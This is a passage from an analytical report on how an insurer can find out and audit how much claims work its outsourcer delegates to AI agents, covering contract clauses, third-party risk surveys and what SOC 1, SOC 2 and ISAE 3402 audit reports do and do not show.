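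*M*[*α* − *τ* − *τ* ln(*α*/*τ*)]

Comparing this profit for a cheap model and a strong one gives the share at which the seller switches. Suppose the cheap model has *M* = 70 and *τ* = 0.05, and the strong one has *M* = 90 and *τ* = 0.10 (invented values). The seller uses the cheap model until the buyer offers about 68% of the value. Quality then jumps to 77, but the buyer keeps only 24. If the buyer offers 22% instead, the seller uses the cheap model and quality is only 54, but the buyer keeps 42. So this buyer is better off knowingly paying for the worse model. In other cases, the strong model is worth running at a lower share than the cheap one, so the seller never uses the cheap one.

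This supports paying by results, because a buyer who knows which models exist and what they cost can infer which one the seller uses, even without a right to inspect it. Sreenivas and Larson also fitted the formulas to six pairs of openly available models answering mathematics and general-knowledge questions. A simulated buyer and seller, each learning by trial and error, came close to the predicted contract and choice of model.

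But the result depends on assumptions that suit those test questions better than insurance claims. It assumes that the buyer knows the seller's costs, and measuring quality is outside the paper's scope. Anyone with the answer key can mark a mathematics test, but judging whether an insurer should have paid for a leaking roof can take as long as handling the claim. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) adds that evaluation is noisy, so a seller who pays for the good model may still get a bad score, and may decide the good model isn't worth the risk.

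### Contract terms that are meant to help

Lawyers who advise clients have proposed contract terms that would require suppliers to disclose more. Their advice is good evidence of what a careful client would ask for, but not of how often suppliers agree.

The customer-side model clauses in *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, would require a vendor to identify any outside general-purpose model in its product. A practice note for financial firms in Solicitors Journal would let the client approve or reject individual AI tools. A client could have both terms and still not know what it has delegated, since the same model can draft letters or refuse claims. Mayer Brown's proposed "delegation of authority" is more useful here because it sets out what agents may do, what they may not do and when they must stop and ask a person.

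Consent works only if the client is able to refuse. SCL expects clients to have little room to refuse the model and cloud companies on which an outsourcer depends. It suggests that contracts may end up giving the client some control over ordinary subcontractors but little over those that run the AI. A client also has to renew its consent as the work changes. The Solicitors Journal note warns that services added late in a long contract may receive less scrutiny than the original deal.

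Contracts can set detailed terms for notice of model changes. The Solicitors Journal note recommends a minimum notice period, a test environment in which the client can check the new version, and a right to postpone it. Bridge and colleagues propose letting the client keep a given version for at least 12 months, after which the vendor must give 90 days' notice before withdrawing it. Both periods are negotiable. Vendors object that maintaining old versions is expensive.

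Such a clause could work exactly as written and still miss a large increase in delegation. The outsourcer could raise the limit for automatic settlements from £300 to £3,000 without changing the model, so the insurer would also need notice of changes to settings and permissions. If a system learns continuously, SCL observes, a supplier who must get approval for every change would be in breach whenever the AI improved itself, so everyday changes may have to be exempt from approval. The supplier will often decide which changes count as everyday.

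Log retention would give the auditor the most direct evidence. SCL recommends that outsourcers keep logs of the AI's decisions, malfunctions and tests. Mayer Brown wants the decision logs in structured, legible form, and the Solicitors Journal note recommends that the supplier keep them for a defined period after the contract ends. Keeping logs after the contract ends conflicts with standard privacy advice. The deletion clause that Bridge and colleagues propose requires the vendor to destroy the customer's data, explicitly including logs, within 30 days of the contract's end, with exceptions for backups and legal duties. An insurer that copied both terms into one contract could oblige its outsourcer to both keep and destroy the same file. Handing the logs to the insurer before deletion would avoid the conflict. The toolkit already requires such a handover for customer-specific prompts and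 settings.

The toolkit also calls for audit logs of access to customer data and actions on it, in enough detail for security investigations. Such a log might show that an agent opened a claim file at 10:02 and changed it at 10:03, but not why it refused the claim or whether anyone could have stopped it.

Audit rights traditionally give the client access to the supplier's information, devices, staff and premises. As SCL points out, visiting an office and interviewing people is less informative when an agent does the work, which makes the quality of the supplier's records more important. The audit clause in the toolkit allows one visit a year to verify compliance with the section on security, or more if a regulator requires it or a security incident has occurred. An insurer that obtained this clause in full would still have no clear right under it to ask how many claims the agents decided.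 Vendors often want to replace routine checks with a SOC 2 report, an accountant's report mainly on security controls. Bridge and colleagues caution that such a report may not cover risks specific to AI.

The Solicitors Journal note says clients can usually do without the model's code and the full datasets, but should ask for validation summaries, monitoring results and evidence of how people supervise the AI. A supplier can provide these without giving away its technology. Legal 500 warns that clients who wait until something goes wrong may find that their investigation depends on technical records they never obtained a contractual right to see.

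All these terms bind only the company that signs them, so the client needs flow-down clauses to reach the rest of the chain. The outsourcer has to impose the duties on the software vendor, and the vendor on the model provider. Bargaining power weakens along the chain. Cobbe and colleagues note that a large provider depends very little on any one customer, while each customer may depend on it for a critical function. SCL expects that an outsourcer without leverage may pass the provider's own terms and restrictions on to the client. The insurer would then get those restrictions instead of the duties it asked for.

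### "We don't own the model"

The Mondaq commentary details suppliers' argument for those limits. Suppliers buy access to the model on the provider's standard terms, which they can't realistically negotiate, and often learn of a change at the same time as every other customer. They did not build the model, can't see what data went into it and can't test everything it may produce. Any promise they make about it exposes them to a loss they can't recover from the provider.

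Clients answer that a supplier has always been responsible for the subcontractors it chooses. Cloud computing is the precedent. Suppliers once argued that a failure at a big cloud company was like a power cut and shouldn't count against them. Clients replied that the supplier had chosen the cloud company, signed a contract with it and built a product around it. Suppliers eventually accepted part of the risk, and paid for backup systems and insurance or put the cost into their prices. This took time, and many clients kept critical work out of the cloud until the safeguards improved.

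The cloud precedent is of limited use for AI agents. A cloud failure mostly affects whether a service is available and secure, and engineers can reduce that risk with spare capacity, whereas the model affects what the service does. If the outsourcer's cloud provider fails, the insurer's claims stop and everyone notices. A change in how the model assesses water damage could go unnoticed, because claims would still be processed. A backup model would not help much, since it might assess the damage differently again.

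So the supplier has a fair case for refusing to guarantee how the model will behave. But much of what an auditor of delegation needs concerns things the supplier does control. The Mondaq commentary's list of these includes what the supplier's agents may do and what record they leave. Our outsourcer can say how many claims it sends to agents, what limits it has set and which of its employees reviewed the results without help from the model provider, so not owning the model is no reason to withhold that information.

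Only the model provider holds some records, such as the exact version that ran and certain logs. A client may try to get rights directly from the provider. The Mondaq commentary says this is possible for important deployments, though not always feasible, and recommends it in addition to the supplier's own responsibility. Otherwise, the client can insist on seeing the terms the supplier accepted from the provider. The Solicitors Journal note advises financial firms to refuse any deal in which the supplier's liability is narrower than the protection the supplier has obtained from the provider, and to consider another supplier if the provider's terms rule out acceptable liability.

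### Does the client need to know?

The Solicitors Journal note says that a client may not need to know which tools its supplier uses if AI is only an incidental tool and the client is comfortable with the supplier's resilience. When AI is simply part of the supplier's solution, the note advises the client to test the supplier's quality checks and says that testing the model's accuracy is unlikely to be necessary.

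Measuring results catches errors by careless people as well as by faulty software, and it works for tools that nobody thought to list in the contract. A requirement to measure results is also harder to satisfy with paperwork. An insurer that carefully re-examines a thousand claims may know more about how its policyholders fare than one with a perfect inventory of its outsourcer's models.

The argument depends on somebody measuring the results independently. According to the same note, if the supplier uses AI both to do the work and to check it, the client can no longer assume that the checks are an independent safeguard.

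An example with invented error rates shows how misleading the supplier's figures can then become. Suppose the outsourcer's agents decide 420,000 claims a year and get 4% of them, or 16,800, wrong. An independent check that catches 90% of the errors finds 15,120 and misses 1,680. If the checking agent instead runs on the same model, tends to misread the same documents, and catches only 30%, it finds 5,040 errors and misses 11,760. The outsourcer with the bad check would report an error rate of 1.2%, and one with the good check would report 3.6%. An insurer that compared the two reports would pick the outsourcer that misses more errors.

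Human checkers can share blind spots too, particularly if they learned the job from the same manual. A second AI system can be a useful check, since a different model with different instructions might catch errors that a tired supervisor would miss. The client has to find out whether the supplier's checkers, human or AI, share blind spots, and it can't do so from the supplier's own error rate.

The insurer could have its own staff decide a random sample of claims again, without seeing the agent's answers. In a sample of 1,000, they should find about 4 remaining errors if the check was good and about 28 if it was bad, a difference far too large to be chance. At 20 minutes a claim, this would take one person about nine weeks. The reviewers would need the original photographs and letters, because a summary written by the agent might repeat its mistakes. Complaints are a poor substitute, because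 customers who are overpaid rarely complain, and those wrongly paid nothing may give up.

Good average results can also hide a serious problem. If 1% of the 420,000 decisions were wrong, the outsourcer would meet a 99% accuracy target even if all 4,200 errors concerned customers in the same few towns. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of these errors, perhaps too few to reveal the pattern. The insurer would have to sample more heavily wherever it had reason to suspect unequal treatment, and knowing how the agents decide would help it identify those places.

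An auditor can't track delegation from the results, because a correctly settled claim looks the same whoever settled it. She would need the outsourcer to add a field to its monthly claims file stating whether a person or an agent made each decision. The field would take little work to add and wouldn't require any disclosure about the model. It would also be easy to fill in wrongly, so she would want to compare a sample of the "person" entries with the vendor's timestamps.

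## How does third-party risk management work, and what does it miss?

Companies usually decide what to ask of their suppliers through third-party risk management, the routine by which they list, rate, vet, contract with and monitor them. Guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2023) and two other US banking agencies describes a continuous cycle of planning, due diligence, contract negotiation, monitoring and termination. The agencies advise banks to keep a complete inventory of their third parties and to reassess the risk of each one periodically.

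Our invented insurer might divide the work like this:

| Step | Who does it | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Procurement | A list of suppliers, with a responsible manager for each |
| Risk rating | The risk team, with the department that wants the service | A rating and the reasons for it |
| Questionnaire and evidence review | The supplier answers, and security and compliance staff review | Answers, policies, certificates and accountants' reports |
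| Approval | The department head, or a board committee for critical services | A signed decision and a list of faults to fix |
| Monitoring | The department that uses the service, and the risk team | Service reports, incident notices and security scores |
| Reassessment | The staff who did the first review | A new set of answers and a new rating |
| Exit | Procurement, IT and the department | An exit plan, closed accounts and proof that the supplier deleted the data |

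The rating matters most because it determines how closely the insurer examines the supplier at every later step. A supplier rated low-risk may fill in one short form and have no further contact with the risk team.

US regulators let each bank choose who runs the process. The governance section of their *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, carried by InsuranceNewsNet, mentions business lines, compliance, information security, procurement and risk management as options. The choice affects which questions the supplier gets. ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), based on a Ponemon Institute survey of 1,465 people, found that information security leads supplier assessments at 30% of organisations, IT at 22% and a dedicated third-party risk team at 20%. Security staff naturally ask where data goes and who can log in. A claims manager is more likely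 to notice that software has begun settling claims, but usually doesn't run the assessment.

Most financial institutions in Ncontracts' *The State of Third-Party Risk Management 2026* (2026) use a hybrid arrangement where a central team sets the standards and business units deal with vendors day to day. This means the claims manager reads the vendor's release notes while the central team keeps its rating of the vendor, so the rating changes only if the two talk. The central team is usually small. Ncontracts found that 63% of programmes have one or two full-time employees, and that more than half of institutions oversee at least 300 vendors.

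Many clients also pay outsiders to vet their suppliers. KPMG's *Achieving resilience in third-party risk management* (2026), a survey of 851 professionals, reports that more than 80% of organisations use managed services, outsourcing or both for parts of the work. KPMG, which sells such services, says the leading ones use AI to screen suppliers in bulk. An auditor of delegation may therefore have to add supplier vetting to her list of decisions that AI makes for the client.

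An exit plan could help an insurer find out whether its outsourcer has automated claims decisions. The OCC advises banks to plan how they would move an outsourced activity to another supplier or bring it in-house. To plan this for claims, an insurer has to ask how many people the outsourcer employs on the work. Suppose the outsourcer handles 600,000 claims a year and one handler can decide 3,000. It would need 200 handlers if people decided every claim, but only 60 if AI agents decided 70% of them. An insurer that finds only 60 handlers has good reason to ask who or what decides the other 420,000 claims.

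### An agent that arrives a month after approval

One example is the vendor of the claims software that the insurer's own staff use. Procurement adds the vendor to the inventory in January. The risk team rates it high-risk because the software holds customers' bank details. The vendor answers 200 questions, encloses a security certificate, and truthfully states that its product makes no decisions about customers. The insurer approves the vendor on 1 March.

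On 1 April a routine update adds an agent that can settle small claims. The claims department, which has a backlog, switches it on. Nobody has bought anything or signed a new contract, so nothing prompts the risk team to reassess the product. Joshua Marpet, the host of an SC Media webcast on suppliers' undeclared AI, describes the problem as "a feature upgrade on the existing products", which the old assessment appears to cover. Monitoring continues, but it tracks uptime and security scores, which don't change.

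The next annual review begins on 1 March the following year. If it takes five months, the risk team learns of the agent 16 months after it arrived. If the agent settles 10% of the 400,000 claims that the insurer handles itself each year, it will have settled about 53,000 by then.

Five months is not unusually slow. ProcessUnity reports that 60% of organisations need four months or more to complete an assessment. If reviews start every *T* months and take *D* months, and vendors add AI at random times, the average delay before the client finds out is

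*T*/2 + *D*

An annual review that takes five months gives an average delay of 11 months. Switching to quarterly reviews cuts the delay to 6.5 months, and finishing the annual review in one month cuts it to 7. So a client with slow reviews could gain almost as much by speeding them up as by doing four times as many, and with far less work.

A review, however quick, will miss the agent unless someone asks about it. In ProcessUnity's survey, 18% of respondents said their assessments cover AI, compared with 58% for cybersecurity. The share for AI was 26% in North America and 12% in Asia-Pacific.

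In this example, the insurer's claims department knew about the agent because its staff had switched it on. An auditor would hear about it by spending an afternoon with them, but not by working from the risk team's files.

### Ratings that ignore what the agent may do

ProcessUnity asked organisations how they decide which suppliers to assess. Respondents could choose more than one reason, and between 68% and 69% chose each of the three most common: the supplier is critical to the business, sees the most confidential information, or could affect compliance with regulations. Only 4% chose "other". The list did not include a supplier's power to make decisions, so the survey can't show how many organisations consider it.

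Suppose the insurer buys a small tool that sorts new claims into those it will pay at once and those it will investigate. The tool receives the type of claim, the amount and the postcode, but no names or bank details. If the insurer rates suppliers by their access to data, the tool's supplier gets the lowest rating and the shortest form, even though the tool determines which customers wait three months for their money.

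Rating suppliers by spend can be worse, because agents may cost less than people. At £12 a claim, the outsourcer's contract is worth £7.2 million a year. If the outsourcer replaces handlers with agents and cuts its price to £8, the contract falls to £4.8 million. An insurer that reserves close oversight for contracts above £5 million would relax its checks just as the outsourcer delegated more work to agents.

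A client that followed the OCC's guidance closely would avoid both mistakes. Under the guidance, critical activities may include any that could have significant customer impacts, which covers the sorting tool as well as the outsourcer. But in the Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management Observations and Recommendations for Federal Banking Agencies* (2026), four US trade groups complain that some examiners treat the guidance as a checklist, which pushes banks to spend as much effort on minor vendors as on critical ones. The groups represent the firms being examined, so they have an interest in lighter examinations. KPMG, which doesn't share that interest, also sees companies trying to screen tens of thousands of vendors when perhaps 10 to 20% need a deeper look.

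For the same reason, low coverage is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. ProcessUnity's headline finding is that organisations assess only 36% of their third parties, but the same respondents said they should assess 38%, so on average they are close to the level they think is right. An auditor of delegation should worry more about how organisations choose which third parties to assess.

### What suppliers' answers are worth

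A questionnaire relies on the supplier's own account. The supplier may have reasons to say little about its agents, but even honest answers can mislead. If an insurer asks, "Does your product make automated decisions about our customers?", a supplier whose agent pays claims within limits the insurer has set could sincerely answer no, reasoning that the insurer makes the decisions by setting the rules. The insurer would do better to ask how many claims the software closed last month without a person opening the file, because it can compare that number with its own records.

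Suppliers sometimes can't answer their customers' questions. The Consumer Bankers Association and its co-authors say that newer technology firms often don't know what regulators expect banks to ask. A vendor acting in good faith may also be unable to explain how an opaque AI system was developed, they add, though an auditor of delegation doesn't need that explanation.

ProcessUnity's respondents said that, on average, 43% of vendors' answers need further attention or follow-up. They also use other evidence, including service-level agreements (62%), the vendor's own documents (51%), threat intelligence (47%) and independent security ratings (45%). Accountants' reports on a supplier's controls can add independent evidence. But most of these sources concern security and reliability, and a reviewer could check them all without learning that an agent refuses claims.

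Some suppliers never answer at all, though the best-known figure for this is shaky. ProcessUnity's headline is that 27% of third parties "never respond". The question asked roughly what percentage of the organisation's third parties do not respond to its questionnaires, and respondents chose from bands:

| Share of third parties that do not respond | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Less than 5% | 12% |
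| 5–10% | 16% |
| 11–25% | 20% |
| 26–50% | 22% |
| More than 50% | 23% |

Ponemon extrapolated the 27% average from these bands, and it depends heavily on the value assigned to "more than 50%". With midpoints for the other bands, the average is about 25% if that band is counted as 51%, and 31% if it is counted as 75%. The median respondent is in the 11–25% band. The average also gives a company with 100 suppliers the same weight as one with 10,000, so it isn't the share of all suppliers who stay silent. "Never" is too strong, because 20% of respondents said vendors typically take more than a year to reply, so some of the silent suppliers may just be late.

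The sample also has problems. Ponemon approached 45,675 people and kept 1,465 responses, or about 3%. In the screening question, 41% said their organisation had no programme that conducts third-party risk assessments. Ponemon discarded only 222 of 1,687 returns, so hundreds of these people appear to have stayed in the sample, and it is unclear what they had in mind when they answered questions about their assessments. The survey is reasonable evidence that silence is common, but I would not put much weight on any one percentage.

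The trade groups suggest that many of the suppliers that don't reply are major ones, whose silence does more damage. They say banks often lack the bargaining power to get information from dominant cloud and AI companies, and cannot credibly threaten to go elsewhere. They want regulators to stop criticising banks for failing to obtain information that isn't commercially available. That seems fair to a small bank, which cannot make a huge vendor reply, but it would also remove one of the few reasons a vendor has to reply, because the same groups report that banks use the regulators' guidance as leverage in negotiations.

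ProcessUnity found that 58% of organisations do not assess fourth parties (their suppliers' suppliers), 19% do so only for critical suppliers and 23% do so generally. Yet 51% were confident or highly confident that they could see the fourth parties that might affect them. At least 9% of respondents (51 + 58 − 100) must therefore be confident about fourth parties they don't assess. They might have another source of information, such as a list in the contract, but an auditor shouldn't treat their confidence as evidence.

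The trade groups propose to formally confirm that banks need not supervise fourth parties directly, and need only check that each supplier has a sound programme for managing its own suppliers. This is realistic, because a bank may face legal obstacles even in asking to see a supplier's contracts. But every weakness in the cycle can then recur one step further along the chain. If our insurer asked whether the outsourcer vets its software vendor, the outsourcer would produce last year's questionnaire, which would not include the agent that the vendor added in April.

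### What risk managers and lawyers say they know

The surveys that ask directly about suppliers' AI mostly come from companies that sell a remedy.

Ncontracts, which sells risk-management software to financial institutions, asked whether organisations know which of their third-party vendors "use AI or machine learning within their products or services". It found that 72% were only partially aware and 16% had not assessed vendors' use of AI. MBA Newslink's *Ncontracts* gives the sample as 173 financial services professionals, who answered between November 2025 and January 2026. "Partially aware" could describe an institution that knows about nine in ten of its vendors or only one in ten. The question also covers any machine learning, including the spam filter in an email product, so hardly any institution could honestly claim full awareness. The 16% figure is easier to interpret because it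 counts only institutions that had not made an assessment.

The survey is especially weak on large firms because only 12 respondents, about 7% of the sample, came from organisations with more than 5,000 employees. Ncontracts reports that 66% of this group were slightly or not at all confident about managing AI risk, while MBA Newslink reports 73%. A single missing answer could explain the difference, since 8 out of 12 is 67% and 8 out of 11 is 73%. The group is too small for either figure to support the claim that large institutions are less ready than small ones.

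Dataconomy's *85% of security leaders are flying blind on supply chain threats* (2026) reports a survey for Panorays, which sells software for monitoring suppliers' security. Global Surveyz, a research company, questioned 200 heads of information security at US companies in October 2025. Only 22% had a formal process for vetting AI tools, and 41% monitored risk beyond their immediate vendors. The 41% is close to ProcessUnity's 42% who assess at least some fourth parties, which makes both figures a little more believable. But other findings favor Panorays's software over its two main alternatives: 71% said that traditional questionnaires no longer meet expectations, and 66% called general governance and compliance platforms ineffective for this kind of risk.

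The smallest of these surveys, in Mitratech's *Third‑Party AI*, had 46 respondents, and its sponsor sells governance and risk software. The survey found that many of the respondents' firms leave vendors' AI out of their AI inventories, and that few have ever dropped a vendor over AI. This shows that such firms exist, but the sample is too small to show how common they are.

The most direct measure of how little clients know about their suppliers' use of AI comes from in-house lawyers. The Association of Corporate Counsel and Everlaw, a legal-software company, surveyed 657 in-house legal professionals in 30 countries for Everlaw's *Generative AI's Growing Strategic Value for Corporate Law Departments*. ACC Docket's *The Transparency Gap* reports that 59% did not know whether their outside law firms were using generative AI on their matters. An outside law firm ought to be an easy supplier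 to question, because the client's lawyers understand the work and often speak to the people doing it. Many also know the technology, since 52% of in-house teams used generative AI themselves, up from 23% a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *In-House Lawyers’ Use of Gen AI More Than Doubles in One Year* (2025).

The 59% measures what individual respondents knew. A colleague who manages the law firm's contract might have known more, and some respondents may not have cared as long as the advice was good. Lawyers also use generative AI mostly for drafting and research rather than delegating decisions to it. The survey is a year old, and clients may have started asking since then. Still, companies are unlikely to know more about a distant claims outsourcer's AI than about their own lawyers' AI.

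### How far to discount the sponsors

A company that sells risk-management software has a reason to find that risk management is in a bad state, and it can get that result without inventing data because it chooses the questions, the wording of the answers and the headline. ProcessUnity's "never respond" is one example. Another is Ncontracts' argument that spreadsheets lead to trouble with regulators. Ncontracts says in one place that institutions using manual processes are 71% more likely to receive findings from examiners, and in another that they are 82% more likely. Only about 10% of its respondents, roughly 17 people, use spreadsheets. Over half of the spreadsheet users are institutions with less than $1 billion in assets, so any real difference may come from size.

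Comparisons between years need similar caution. Panorays reports that the share of companies with governance and compliance software rose from 27% to 61% in a year. Companies seldom buy such systems that quickly, so a change in the sample or the question may explain part of the rise. Such a change could also explain part of the rise in "full visibility" from 3% to 15%, which Panorays links to AI-driven tools.

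Survey findings deserve more trust when they make the sponsor's product look less effective, because a seller would not choose them to promote it. Nearly 87% of respondents to Ncontracts' survey already use risk-management software, yet most still don't know which vendors use AI. Even among the most mature programmes, only 3% were very confident about managing AI risk. In ProcessUnity's survey, 58% of respondents use a dedicated platform of the kind the company sells, yet organisations reported an average of 12 breaches or security incidents caused by third parties in a year.

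The Bank of England and FCA, which have nothing to sell, found that only about half of firms monitor AI systems on an ongoing basis. This is consistent with the commercial surveys, so I would accept their general finding that many clients know little about their suppliers' AI, but treat the exact percentages as rough. None of these surveys measures how many decisions suppliers have delegated.

### Remedies and the data they need

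Demi Ben-Ari, a co-founder of Panorays, argued in the SC Media webcast that clients should reassess a supplier when something changes instead of waiting for the annual review. His triggers include new AI features, changed permissions, additional integrations and new arrangements for processing data. A client can detect some of these itself. If a vendor's product needs to connect to the insurer's payment system, for example, the insurer's IT staff have to approve the connection. But our claims agent would need no new permission, because the software could already open claims and issue payments, so the insurer would have to find the agent in the release notes.

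A client can feasibly read release notes if it limits itself to critical vendors. Suppose an institution has 300 vendors and rates 5% of them, or 15, as critical. If each releases new features every two weeks, a pace that one of Mitratech's respondents mentioned, the institution receives 390 notes a year, which take 65 hours to read at ten minutes each. A single full assessment takes more than 40 hours at 63% of the organisations that ProcessUnity surveyed, so the client should reserve full assessments for the few notes that describe a new ability to act. This works for software that the client licenses directly, but an outsourcer does not issue a release note when it moves work from people to agents, so the client depends on a contractual duty of notice to learn of the change.

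Sellers and users mean very different things by "continuous monitoring". ProcessUnity used the term for a question about how often organisations receive updates on a vendor's risk, and 27% answered "yearly" and 18% "never". Where monitoring is frequent, it often relies on outside security ratings and threat feeds, which show whether a vendor has left a server exposed or suffered a breach. A client can buy that information without the vendor's consent, but it reveals almost nothing about who decides claims. To learn that, the client needs a feed of the supplier's activity logs, which only the supplier can provide. The trade groups concede that robust real-time monitoring tools are "still relatively nascent".

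The insurer already knows when it sent each claim to the outsourcer and when the decision came back. If the share of claims decided within five minutes jumps from 1% to 40% in a month, the insurer can ask what changed. But these times don't show how many decisions the agents made. Simple rule-based software would produce the same jump, and an outsourcer that wanted to hide its agents could hold their decisions back for a day.

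The trade groups also want regulators to judge banks on their "circuit breakers", the controls and contractual rights that let a bank isolate a failing system and switch to another supplier or to manual work. These are meant to contain harm, but testing one would also provide evidence of how much work is delegated to agents. Suppose the outsourcer turns its agents off for a day and its handlers carry on as usual. If the number of decisions falls by 70%, the insurer has a good estimate of the share the agents make. The outsourcer would have to agree to the test, and some customers would wait longer for their money.

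A third proposal, from an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, changes the rating itself by sorting agents into three tiers: those that can only read data, those that suggest actions for a person to approve, and those that act on their own. Agents in the top tier would need their own narrowly limited accounts, logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, a way for a person to stop them and a way to undo what they did. The article is about security, and its examples include an agent that rewrites firewall rules, but the tiers also suit insurance claims. An agent that pays windscreen claims within fixed rules would go in the top tier.

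To apply the tiers, a client has to know what an agent can do, what permissions it has and whether anyone approves its actions. The insurer can look up the permissions of agents in its own systems, but it has to ask the outsourcer about the outsourcer's agents, and the answer may be misleading. An agent whose suggestions are approved by a handler counts as middle tier, even if the handler approves one every 12 seconds and the agent is in practice making the decisions.

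The insurer should also combine the autonomy tier with the service's effect on customers. An agent that summarises medical reports is in the lowest tier but may sway thousands of injury claims, while one that orders stationery without approval hardly matters despite being in the top tier. The insurer would need to rate each service separately, since one vendor may sell both a filing system and a claims agent, and rate it again whenever somebody changed a setting. Raising the limit for automatic payments, for example, doesn't change an agent's tier, so the insurer should ask for the current limit each time it asks for the tier.

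## What does a supplier's audit report prove?

A client that cannot inspect its outsourcer can ask for a report by an accountant who has inspected it. This is usually better evidence than a questionnaire, because someone other than the supplier has looked at the records. But the accountant's conclusion is fairly narrow. It covers a set of controls, such as a supervisor's check on large payments, and the supplier has a large say in which ones are included. The accountant can test all of them without asking how many decisions AI agents make.

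### Why one report serves many clients

Suppose the outsourcer handles claims for 40 insurers and each sends its own auditors for two weeks a year. The outsourcer would host 80 weeks of visits, and most of the visitors would ask about the same logins, backups and payment checks. Instead, it hires one accountant to examine the controls once and write a report for all 40 clients.

A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect the clients' financial reporting, such as a check that the outsourcer pays each claim only once. SOC is an American label, and the international standard for the same job is ISAE 3402. According to the *Staff Overview* from the IAASB, the board that sets international auditing standards, ISAE 3402 reports are for clients and their auditors and cover controls relevant to financial reporting. A SOC 2 report covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality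 and privacy. *ISAE 3000 and ISAE 3402 explained*, a guide by the accounting firm Moore Kingston Smith, treats it as equivalent to a report under ISAE 3000, a more general standard.

Security is the only one of the five subjects that a SOC 2 report must cover, and few clients notice this. Processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, is the most relevant to decisions in a claims department, but the outsourcer can leave it out.

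A shared report also has less detail. ISAE 3402, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), allows a supplier to write for the common needs of many clients and omit things that matter to one of them. If the outsourcer uses agents on the claims of only three insurers, it could reasonably think the other 37 don't need to read about them.

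### Type 1 and Type 2

The supplier's managers write a description of their system, listing its controls and what each is meant to achieve. They also sign a statement that the description is fair. The accountant then gives her opinion on both the description and the controls.

A supplier might require a supervisor to review every refused claim above £5,000. For a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the supplier's description is fair and the control is well designed on a single date, say 31 March. She confirms that the software sends these refusals to a supervisor, but gives no opinion on whether the control works from day to day. For a Type 2 report, she also tests whether the control worked throughout a period, often six months or a year, and describes her tests and their results.

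She might pick 25 of the year's large refusals at random and look for evidence of the review. If a fraction *p* of all such refusals skipped it, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none of them is about

(1 − *p*)^*n*

A test of 25 refusals has a 7% chance of finding no failures if one in ten skipped the review, and a 28% chance if one in twenty did. A clean result is therefore decent evidence that the control didn't fail badly, but weak evidence that it failed less than 5% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure when the rate is one in twenty, the auditor would need to test 59 refusals.

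The accountant can give a clean opinion, meaning one without reservations, even when her test finds exceptions. If 2 of the 25 refusals lacked a review, she may conclude that the control worked overall, but she has to list both. ISAE 3402 explains that an exception too small to change her opinion may still matter to a particular client. An insurer that reads only the opinion would miss the sign that perhaps 8% of its large refusals go unreviewed.

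The standard requires the accountant to find out by whom or by what means the supplier applied each control she tests, which helps in tracking delegation. If the supervisor has quietly handed the reviews to an AI agent, a careful Type 2 test has a fair chance of revealing it. But the requirement covers only the controls, so the accountant has no similar duty to find out who or what first refused the claim.

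### Carve-outs

The outsourcer relies on suppliers of its own (fourth parties), and its managers must choose how the report treats them. With the inclusive method, they add the fourth party's controls to the description, and the accountant tests those too. With the carve-out method, they state what kind of service the fourth party provides but leave out its controls, and the accountant doesn't test them. She still examines how the outsourcer monitors the fourth party, but she may only check that someone read the fourth party's own report.

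The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of ISAE 3402 describes the inclusive method, which sounds better for clients, as generally feasible only if the supplier and the fourth party are related or their contract provides for it. A claims-software vendor is unlikely to get such a term from a large model provider. Under the standard, a supplier that begins with the inclusive method may reasonably switch to a carve-out if it cannot get the accountant access to the fourth party. It may not drop part of the examination because it would probably fail that part. These rules make it hard to hide a known failure, but the report can still leave out the companies that are hardest to inspect.

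Each supplier in a chain can carve the next one out of its report. Our invented insurer's outsourcer carves out the claims-software vendor, and the vendor carves out the model provider. The insurer would need three reports to cover all three companies, but it has a contract only with the outsourcer. ISAE 3402 reports also carry a statement that they are intended only for the supplier's clients and those clients' auditors. The insurer is not the vendor's client, so the vendor could refuse to give it a copy.

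### Controls that the client is supposed to run

Suppliers also design their services assuming that clients will run certain controls themselves, which the standards call complementary user entity controls. The outsourcer might state that it expects each insurer to approve agents' limits for settling claims and to check a weekly list of refusals.

The accountant doesn't test whether any insurer does this. She has to state that she hasn't, and that the outsourcer's controls achieve their aims only if the clients' controls work too. Suppose our insurer's staff read the opinion, file the report and never approve a limit. Although nobody has made a false statement, the outsourcer's managers believe the insurer is watching the agents, and the insurer believes the accountant has checked them.

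If the insurer dictates the claims rules and the outsourcer only follows them, the outsourcer may be unable to vouch for the design of the system, and ISAE 3402 applies only where the supplier can do so. An accountant could still test, under a different kind of engagement, whether the outsourcer followed the rules, but she would give no view on whether the rules were good.

### A clean report with the agents left out

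The outsourcer could get a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report that contains nothing about its agents. It would choose two subjects, security and confidentiality, and cover the year to 30 September. Its managers would describe the system as a document platform that stores policyholders' letters, photographs and medical records. The agents read files on the platform but run in the vendor's program, and the managers would treat deciding claims as the claims department's work rather than part of the platform. They would also carve out the vendor, so the auditor would not test the vendor's controls.

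The accountant tests 60 controls over passwords, backups, encryption and the accounts of former staff, and finds no exceptions. During the same year the agents decide 420,000 of our insurer's claims, but she tests none of those decisions.

It is hard to say who, if anyone, did something wrong. SOC 2 reports follow their own American rules, but they use the same two Types and treat fourth parties the same way, so the tests in ISAE 3402 are a good guide to the problem. A description of a system must not omit or distort relevant information, but decisions about claims are arguably not relevant to a document store. An accountant should turn down work whose scope is too narrow to be useful to clients, but even a narrow report is useful to insurers who want to know that their customers' medical records are safe.

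A supplier would find it harder to leave the agents out of a SOC 1 report. Claims payments are among the largest items in an insurer's accounts, and under ISAE 3402 the supplier's description of its system should set out, as appropriate, the computerised and manual procedures it uses to initiate and process transactions. In a Type 2 report, the description must also include relevant changes during the period. Leaving out a move of 420,000 claims from people to agents would be hard to justify. An insurer looking for agents should therefore ask for the SOC 1 report as well, and first read what it says about procedures and changes.

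The report might still not show what kind of system assesses the claims. The managers could write that "the claims system assesses each claim against configured rules", which would be true of both a simple calculator and an agent built on a language model. The vendor might report only on how it hosts the program. ISAE 3402 recognises that a description of general hosting controls may not cover the controls inside the application, which matter more here.

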